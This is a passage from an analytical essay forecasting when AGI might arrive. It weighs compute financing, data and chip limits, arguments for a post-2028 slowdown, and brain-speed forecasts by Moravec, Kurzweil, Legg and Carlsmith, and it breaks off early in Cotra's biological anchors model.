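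If both trends continued for two more years, the five companies would have to raise roughly $1 trillion from outside sources in 2028. By 2030 they would be spending about $6 trillion a year, around a fifth of current US GDP.

Lenders have so far been willing to fund the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic's partners raised nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers and chips. Anthropic had announced the program when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The company repays the debt with Anthropic's lease payments. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays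 5.75 percent interest, while the unguaranteed $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. Google gave similar support for $15.2 billion of loans to build data centers at five sites. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

That is good evidence for the next year or two and weaker evidence for 2030. Most of the lenders relied on the credit of Broadcom and Google as well as Anthropic, and Alphabet, Google's parent, had negative cash flow after investment in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Debt is also becoming more expensive. According to 凤凰网's *Meta出现13年来首次负现金流，AI为最大元凶* (2026), technology companies had issued over $450 billion of debt by October, investors were demanding noticeably higher returns on AI-related bonds, and the rating agency S&P had downgraded Oracle. An S&P executive admitted that the agency cannot see all the liabilities. The Information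 calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 4 GW in the example would cost up to $200 billion, close to the figure that assumes prices don't improve.

A developer could still afford a run of 9.4 × 10^28 FLOP. The system would cost no more than Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026, and the developer could use it for other work after the 180-day run.

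### Training data and the length of a run

Text looks like the scarcest resource in the example. The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words. It also estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use. The 560 trillion tokens in the example are near the bottom of that range.

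Many leading models may need more text than this. A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only a small part of the network to process each token. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) estimates from published experiments that a very sparse model of this type learns most efficiently from about 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the example would need about 1,900 trillion tokens. Repeating text about five times works nearly as well as having five times as much text, but five passes through 40 trillion tokens supply only 200 trillion.

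A shortage of text would not necessarily stop training compute from growing, because developers could turn to video or to text written by other models, or use more compute for reinforcement learning. But the scaling laws assume suitable data, so a shortage would weaken the case for expecting more compute to bring the same improvement as before.

Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, but this source of growth will soon run out. To finish by the same date, a longer run must start earlier, with older chips and methods. Suppose that the progress a fixed budget can buy per day of training grows by a factor of e^g each year. A run of t years that ends on a given date then achieves progress proportional to t × e^(−gt), which is greatest when t = 1/g. If price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, g = ln(1.49 × 3) = 1.5 and the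 best length is about eight months. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects developers to reach it around 2027, with a 90 percent range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs contribute 1.4-fold growth a year, and without them the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would fall to 3.6-fold. The best length is greater when progress is slower, reaching 16 months if price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 1.5-fold.

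### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, two years on

The 2024 study estimated the largest training run that each resource would allow, and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if companies were willing to pay for them.

| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
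| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Communication delays matter because a model has to finish processing one batch of data before it can learn from the next. Adding chips speeds up each batch only up to a point, so a large enough training run would take too long no matter how many chips the developer had.

The supply of power and chips has since grown at least as fast as the study assumed. The study projected 1 to 5 GW of power for a single site in 2030, and the largest site was already near the bottom of that range in 2026. Its central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalent chips would be available for training by 2030. If sales keep growing at the current rate, the total number bought worldwide for all purposes will pass that figure by the end of 2027.

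Training runs have fallen behind the trend. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year, starting from Astra. The forecast of what is feasible therefore still looks sound, and perhaps conservative about chips. It is less clear whether anyone will do such a run, because developers have found other profitable uses for their chips.

Growth will probably be uneven over the next two years. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two very large sites should then bring the record for site size back to its trend by early 2028.

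### How far chips can shrink

Better chips could keep training compute growing after budgets stop rising, so a long-range forecast depends on how long chips can improve. Much of the past improvement came from smaller transistors. In a transistor, a voltage on a part called the gate switches a current on or off. If the gate becomes only a few nanometers long, electrons leak past it even when the switch is off, which wastes power and heats the chip. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometers across, so the shrinking has to stop eventually. ("3-nanometer" and similar names for manufacturing processes are marketing labels, and the gates are several times longer.)

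In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated when this would happen. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that the size of the transistors and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explained almost all the growth in speed. They projected both features forward, assuming that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. In their model, progress stops between about 2027 and 2035, when a GPU can do 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's B200 already does almost 10^14.

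One reply is that 32-bit speed is now a poor measure of AI chips because most recent gains came from tensor cores and shorter numbers. This helps explain past progress, but those gains are hard to repeat, so it is a weaker reason for optimism about the 2030s. Another reply is that speed per dollar can improve even if speed per chip stalls. Manufacturers can join or stack more pieces of silicon, and a mature manufacturing process becomes cheaper as factories pay off their equipment. Heat limits stacking, so energy efficiency is important. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. If efficiency improves by 28 to 40 percent a year, that would take 16 to 21 years.

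The physical limits are therefore unlikely to determine whether a training run of 10^29 FLOP happens around 2030. They matter much more for forecasts that depend on chips improving steadily into the 2040s.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's essay gives the clearest argument that growth will soon slow. The Abilene site that OpenAI was due to use in 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and be about 160 times as fast as the computer that trained GPT-4 in 2022. That is growth of 3.55-fold a year, with about 1.4-fold coming from better price-performance and the rest from larger budgets. Nesov put the cost of the Abilene system at $22–28 billion. On the same trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks the 2028 system is only just plausible and the 2030 system is impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial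 success by then.

Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, which improves 1.4-fold a year. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but at this slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

The evidence so far supports the early part of this argument. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene reached about 1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, which is what 400,000 Blackwell chips would provide. But Nesov's $140 billion system would be as fast as about 15 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects the largest site at the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, to have the equivalent of only 3.7 million. Unless developers link several sites, the slowdown may come a little before Nesov's date.

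One commenter on the essay expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink once demand stopped growing, which would make computing power cheaper. Nesov calculated that even removing the margins would save less than three years. Another commenter thought that chip factories would keep expanding and that total growth would settle at about 1.56-fold a year, in which case the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. Chips could also improve more slowly than 1.4-fold a year, because their progress depends on enormous research spending, which chip makers would probably cut if their sales stopped growing.

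### Whether revenue can keep up

Sales are growing quickly enough to make a sudden stop unlikely. Epoch AI has published an estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing only three- to fourfold. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in the spring of 2026, about five times its level the previous December. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue still to come. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft recently lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late to deliver capacity.

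Revenue has not caught up with spending, however. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, gives third-quarter cloud revenue of $46 billion at Amazon, $33 billion at Microsoft's Azure and $31 billion at Google. These figures are up 39, 48 and 103 percent from a year earlier, or about 56 percent combined. Over the same period, capital spending by these three companies and Meta rose 84 percent. S&P expects six of the largest spenders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. To recover, they will have to increase their spending more slowly than their income grows for a while.

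Multiplying the yearly growth factors of spending and price-performance gives the approximate growth of the world's computing power. With spending growing 70 percent a year and price-performance 49 percent, computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the same as the observed growth in chip sales. The same calculation can be repeated for different futures for spending to compare them.

| Yearly growth in spending | What it matches | Yearly growth in compute | Time to grow 100-fold |
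|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | capital spending since 2023 | 2.5-fold | 5 years |
| 56% | recent cloud revenue | 2.3-fold | 5.5 years |
| 23% | operating cash flow since 2023 | 1.8-fold | 7.6 years |
| 0% | budgets stop growing | 1.5-fold | 11.5 years |

If spending slows only enough to match cloud revenue, a forecast changes little. Nesov's conclusion holds only if budgets almost stop growing. If AI keeps earning money but does not transform the economy, the most likely outcome after 2028 seems to be between the second and third rows. A crash in which investors lose confidence would, for a few years, be worse than any row in the table.

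### What a bend does to the date

Suppose training compute starts at 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, quadruples each year until the end of 2029, and then grows by 50% a year.

| Compute required for AGI | Date without a bend | Date with a bend |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 2030 | 2031 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 2031 | 2036 |
| 10^31 FLOP | 2033 | 2042 |
| 10^33 FLOP | 2036 | 2053 |

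After the bend, each order of magnitude takes 5.7 years instead of 1.7, so an error in the target moves the date much further.

A bend also means that a forecaster should expect AGI later if it has not arrived by 2030, because each year of rapid growth is more likely to produce AGI than each year after it. For example, a forecaster might think the requirement is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude from 10^27 to 10^35 FLOP. The fast phase covers 1.8 of these eight orders of magnitude, so the chance of AGI is about 7.5 percent a year until the end of 2029, then about 2.2 percent a year. In 2026, this forecaster's median date is 2042. If 2030 begins without AGI, the median moves to 2047.

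Better algorithms would partly offset the slowdown in compute growth, provided they keep improving. If they continue to multiply effective compute by three each year, it grows more than a thousandfold before 2030 and reaches the equivalent of 10^30 FLOP with today's methods before compute growth slows. It reaches 10^33 FLOP in 2032 if compute growth doesn't slow, and in 2034 if it does. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, to about 1.4-fold a year, the date is 2038. In practice the slowdown would arrive gradually. One reply to Nesov's essay estimated that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not look obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn to use the chips they have.

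### Deliberate limits

Governments or developers could also decide to slow the growth. Epoch AI's 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, still expected the main trends to continue, but listed tight regulation among the most credible reasons they might not. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed that the government be able to block risky training and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

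A 90-day wait would barely slow growth. If the size of training runs grows fourfold a year, a run ten times larger comes 20 months later. Even if every wait delayed the next such run by the full 90 days, the interval would be 23 months and growth would be 3.3-fold a year. The power to block training could slow growth much more, depending on how often a government used it.

The effect on later years depends on what the rules restrict. If they delay training runs but companies keep building data centers, chips accumulate, and the first run after the delay can be large enough to return to the old trend. A forecaster should then move the date back by roughly the length of the delay. Limits on chip production or data-center construction would lower the growth rate, and the date would move back further with each year they lasted. Investors would probably react to either kind of rule before it took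 effect. Fitzgerald already qualifies a forecast of $1 trillion in capital spending by four companies in 2027 with "Barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

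## Setting the target by the brain's speed, and the 2029 date

The oldest way to decide how much computation AGI requires starts from the human brain. A forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then extends the trend in computer prices to predict when a machine that fast will become affordable.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s his mainframe computer was far too slow for even simple three-dimensional vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, hardware trends could not show when AGI would arrive.

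Moravec's (1998) three-step calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina well, and robot-vision programs do similar work.

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. That is 10^7 detections per second.
2. An efficient program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.
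3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

The third step assumes that every piece of the brain does as much computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calls this "a risky extrapolation". In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, which gave 10^13. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so switching to volume raised the estimate tenfold.

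Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's speed against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would have made the two about equal. But nobody has measured that efficiency, and if the brain ran at 10^16 instructions per second, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would have fitted the match result just as well.

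Moravec answered McCarthy with the history of the field. From 1960 to 1990 computers became much cheaper, but AI researchers used the savings to buy smaller machines, and the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive cars. He concluded that a lack of computing power had been holding AI back.

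### Affordable hardware or human-level AI?

Moravec's calculation in *Mind Children* (1988) is about hardware. He expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to match them by 2030. Within half a century, by around 2038, he expected robots that could reason much better than people and see and move about as well as people. The prediction of AGI by 2028 that is often credited to him comes from the published description of the book, which gives forty years for machines to reach "human equivalence".

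A decade later, Moravec still kept the two dates apart. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

| When he made the forecast | Speed needed (per second) | What he expected | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo program |
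| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A home computer | Before 2030 |
| 1999 | 10^14 | A robot with a human intellect | By 2040 |

Moravec's 2004 account of his 1988 forecast gives the price as $10,000 and the date as 2020 or 2030. In both versions, he expected the hardware in the 2020s and a human-level machine about ten years later.

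The hardware forecasts from 1988 onward have held up well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second, six years ahead of the book's deadline. By late 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought a peak speed of about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, very close to the 1998 target. (That leaves out the rest of the computer, but $1,000 in 1998 was also worth about twice as much.)

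### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's graph covers electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, according to his statements collected as *Ray Kurzweil*. A trend that has continued through several changes of technology is better evidence than Moore's Law alone, since it does not depend on transistors getting smaller. The podcast network TWiT reports that he puts the total growth in computing power at 75 quadrillion-fold. Over the 85 years from 1939 to 2024, that is one doubling every 18 months.

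AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, analyzed Kurzweil's 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), which cites 10^26 calculations per second for all living human brains together. Divided among roughly ten billion people, that is 10^16 each, or 100 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil has also used a target of about a trillion calculations per second, which is 10,000 times lower. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it would reach the two targets 20 years apart, yet his date has stayed at 2029.

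The date originally referred to the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil still gives 2029 as the year computers will pass it. Passing the test might require less than AGI, since a machine could converse convincingly without being able to do most people's jobs.

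In the 2005 book, Kurzweil called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year, and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. He therefore expected to have both the hardware and the software by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never compared the rates of hardware and software progress in years, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready in time.

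A separate calculation gives 2045 for the singularity, which Kurzweil describes as a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability. AI Impacts reconstructs it roughly as follows:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second.
- The world will then be spending $10^12 a year on computation, so each year's new computers will add at least 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all living human brains.
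- Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity, because it does not yet expand human intelligence enough.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

AI Impacts finds no reason why a factor of a billion should mark the transformation when the events of the early 2030s would not. The hardware assumptions are also much too optimistic. To go from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 13 years, price-performance would have to grow nearly fivefold every year. At the recent rate of 49 percent a year, the increase would take 52 years. At that rate, $1,000 will not buy even the initial 10^17 operations per second until the early 2040s, which is already behind schedule.

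### Shane Legg's late 2020s

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, reached a similar date while relying less on the brain's speed. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he wrote that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of his distribution, with a 90 percent range of 2018 to 2036.

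Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and thought that computing power was no longer likely to be the obstacle. The main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help them search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models powerful enough to do the job of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in an AGI.

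In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Legg's range was too narrow. He argued that other people who knew as much about AI and neuroscience disagreed strongly, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be 90 percent confident. Legg answered that few people followed both fields and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased.

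He has hardly changed his forecast since. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he discussed why he expected AGI around 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he more recently gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected AI with the full range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at a provisional 65 percent.

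### An argument with no single author

The popular argument that AGI will arrive around 2029 because GPUs are outpacing Moore's Law combines claims from Kurzweil and Huang. Kurzweil predicted the date, but his graph begins decades before GPUs existed. Huang made the claim about GPUs, and his March 2024 forecast also points to 2029, but he did not derive the forecast from that claim.

Huang's five years applied only to passing human tests. *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (Nellis, 2024) reports that he thought AGI might be much further away by other definitions, because scientists still disagree about how to describe the workings of the mind. Asked at the same event how many chip factories AI would need, he said he was improving computing "by a million times over 10 years". Huang's Law, at 25-fold every five years, gives only a 625-fold improvement in ten years. His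 larger figure presumably includes better algorithms and bigger systems, since he mentioned algorithms in the same answer.

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, came closest to making the whole argument. In his model, the ability of a brain or an artificial neural network depends mainly on how much computation it has used for learning. For a person, he multiplied about 10^16 operations per second by the 10^9 seconds in 30 years to get 10^25 operations. He put animals and AI systems on the same scale: a honey bee at 10^17, the image classifier AlexNet at 5 × 10^17, a raven at 2 × 10^22 and GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23. He extended the growth of training runs and counted on Nvidia's next GPUs to make 10^25 operations affordable. On that basis, he expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032, and gave AGI a 75 percent chance by 2032.

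GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra used about 94 times that amount. This doesn't refute the model, because it treats 10^25 as uncertain by about a factor of ten and assumes AGI becomes more likely as more projects pass it. But the ranking depends on Cannell's own comparisons between very different abilities. For example, he placed a program that plays the video game Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that. The model is also a simple case of the training-based method that later forecasters developed in more detail, since it counts the computation used for learning.

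### How fast is the brain?

The most thorough study of the question is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that estimates the computing power needed to reproduce what the brain's parts do. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high figures gives 10^17 FLOP/s.

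Moravec's method scales up from the retina, which computers can already imitate. Carlsmith gives it less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some recent models of retinal neurons also need far more computation than Moravec assumed. Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than that many operations per second. The last method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, uses the brain's internal communication.

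Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are estimates of how much would be enough, and a program that works differently from the brain might need much less.

### Rebuilding the 2029 date

With these figures it is possible to reconstruct the date. In late 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought a peak of about 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips achieve a third of their peak, $1,000 buys 2.9 × 10^13 useful FLOP/s. Price-performance grows 49 percent a year, so the wait for Moravec's 10^14 is

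log(10^14 / 2.9 × 10^13) / log(1.49) = 3.1 years

Counting from the end of 2025, the date is early 2029.

Other choices are just as reasonable, and most of them give different dates:

| Speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | When $1,000 of chips is enough | When $100,000 of chips is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith, low end) | already passed | already passed |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2029 | already passed |
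| 10^15 (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 2034 | already passed |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2040 | 2029 |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith, high end) | 2046 | 2034 |

The argument's premise about GPUs hardly affects the date for Moravec's target. With $1,000 to spend, Huang's Law gives late 2027 and Moore's Law gives mid-2029. The $1,000 limit matters far more. Moravec chose it because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only if they cost less than people, but a company trying to build the first AGI can pay much more.

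Without the price limit, computers passed these targets some time ago. Nvidia's B200 has a peak of about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so one chip exceeds Carlsmith's 10^15 even at a third of that speed. About $3.4 million worth of chips reaches 10^17 at late-2025 prices. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17 in 2020. Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, has a peak of about 1.5 × 10^21, which exceeds the level that Carlsmith thought AGI had at most a 10 percent chance of needing.

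Fugaku did not become an AGI in 2020 because nobody had a program that would have made it one. Training such a program also takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. The date when hardware reaches the brain's speed is therefore at best the earliest date AGI could arrive, and that date has passed unless the brain is much faster than Carlsmith thinks.

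If the software arrives after the hardware, AGI could spread very quickly. A writer at the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, asked around 2008 whether the "secret sauce" of AI might be discovered when the computing power to run a human-level program was already cheap and plentiful. At a third of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could run about 500,000 programs that each needed 10^15 FLOP/s.

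The need for memory might greatly reduce that number. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have about 1.1 terabytes in total, so holding that much would take around 700 chips and cost roughly $18 million at the H100's price. Moravec expected memory and speed to grow together, as they had throughout the history of computing, but AI chips are far faster relative to their memory than he assumed. An AGI might need much less than 100 terabytes, since today's leading models store far fewer numbers than the brain has synapses.

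### Software, curves and brains

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known objection to Kurzweil in 2011. They argued that AGI needs software based on a deep understanding of the mind, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. In their view, progress slows as scientists learn more about the brain and find it more complicated, an effect they called the "complexity brake". AI Impacts considers the speed of this kind of progress a key disagreement between Kurzweil and his critics.

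Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple, because the genome is too small to specify the brain in detail. Moravec had made a similar point in 1998. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has 100 billion neurons, so most of what an adult brain contains must come from learning.

Events since then have weakened Allen's objection without supporting Kurzweil's account of where the software would come from. Developers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data instead of reverse-engineering the brain, and they still only partly understand how those networks work. Allen was probably right that neuroscience would not produce the software by 2029, but he was wrong to assume that AI could not advance without it. His objection still has some force if AGI requires an ability that training does not produce.

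Another complaint is that these forecasters chose whichever curves suited them. Later data have borne out exponential growth, but not the acceleration that Moravec and Kurzweil both believed in. Moravec saw the doubling time for computer power fall from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and to one year in the 1990s. In 1999 an ordinary personal computer was about a million times too slow to match his estimate for the brain, and 20 more yearly doublings would have closed the gap in 2019. Instead progress slowed, and GPU price-performance doubled only about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. Moravec's hardware date held up because he allowed 30 or 40 years, which required a doubling only every 18 months to two years.

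The choice of machine is more arbitrary than the choice of data. Supercomputers reached 10^14 operations per second by 2005, and a chip costing about $10,000 did so by 2020, but a $1,000 machine reaches that speed only around the end of the 2020s. A forecaster can therefore pick the price that gives a date they already find plausible.

Uncertainty about the brain's speed is a more serious problem for predicting a particular year. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of 10,000, which takes 23 years to cover at 49 percent annual growth. Carlsmith warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures. The usual reply is that exponential growth soon makes up for such errors, and for large budgets it already has. But once computers have passed every plausible estimate of the brain's speed, those estimates cannot help to distinguish 2029 from 2035.

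### Reasoning or luck?

In 2026, the early forecasts look good compared with what most experts said at the time. Moravec wrote in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers expected fully intelligent machines to take a few centuries. Experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 put Kurzweil's milestone 100 years away, according to TWiT. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. Even recent forecasters have tended to be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most.

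Still, nobody can yet confirm the 2029 forecast, and agreement from the heads of AI companies is not an independent test. The similar dates from other forecasters are not separate confirmations either, because Legg was already weighing Kurzweil's claims about computing power in 2009, and Cannell cited Moravec's 1988 forecast as a success. People also remember the forecasts that turned out well. Armstrong and Sotala discussed an early one in 2012 that failed, Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that a machine would pass his test by 2000.

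Luck would be the natural explanation if experts predicted AI no better than amateurs do. The usual source for that claim is Armstrong and Sotala's study, but AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* traces the finding to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that it was a mistake.

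Some of the early reasoning was clearly sound. Moravec argued that computing power set the pace of AI and that programs which learn would replace hand-written ones as computers got faster, and both claims proved correct. Legg's guess that machine learning would produce very powerful general models within ten years fits the language models of 2019 and 2020 well. He deserves credit for the mechanism as well as the year, since he could have named a similar date for worse reasons.

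Kurzweil's record is more mixed. He says that 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct to within a year, but he scored them himself. He correctly predicted that computing would keep getting cheaper, but not how quickly. He also expected brain research to supply the software, but it turned out not to be the main source.

Moravec was wrong about which abilities would come first. In 1999 he expected robots by 2010 that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, using only 5 × 10^9 instructions per second. By 2010 ordinary computers were faster than that, but no such robot was on sale. He had written that his central assumption would be wrong if machines with enough computing power to match the whole brain still lacked some human or animal skill. Household robots come closest to such a case, although their problem may be a lack of training.

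Luck also played a part, because two large errors partly cancelled out. The brain-speed method ignores the cost of training, which makes its dates too early, and how much developers would be willing to spend, which makes them too late. In 1998 Moravec thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, though he noted in the same article that a trained program can be copied. The 100,000 GPUs that trained Astra would cost $2.6 billion even at the price of an H100. A $20 million system bought at the end of 2025 could perform only about 5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, a quarter of what GPT-4 needed. If budgets had stayed at that level and chips kept improving by 49 percent a year, a run the size of Astra's would not have been possible until about 2039.

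## Setting the target by the cost of training: the biological anchors model

A forecaster can avoid both errors by asking when a developer could afford to train an AGI. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) presents the best-known model of this kind, built for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra's target was a "transformative model", a single AI model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI.

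Cotra used the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. But "training a brain" could mean one childhood or the whole of evolution, so she made six estimates, which she called biological anchors. Each estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Epoch AI explains that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives.

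### From brain speed to training compute

Three of the anchors assume a neural network of roughly the kind developers already build. They share one formula:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). D is the number of data points it learns from, and H, the horizon length, is how many subjective seconds each data point takes. For a medium horizon, the calculation goes like this:

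1. The brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, the central figure from Carlsmith's study.
2. The model needs ten times as much, so F is 10^16. Human inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but a model can do without many of the skills that evolution gave people.
3. In existing networks, each parameter would take part in somewhere between 0.1 and 1,000 operations per subjective second. Cotra chose about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.
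4. Larger models need more data. In a smaller example, Cotra used 1,700 × P^0.8 data points for a model with P parameters. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, D is about 6.5 × 10^14.
5. The middle of the medium range for H is about 32,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours.

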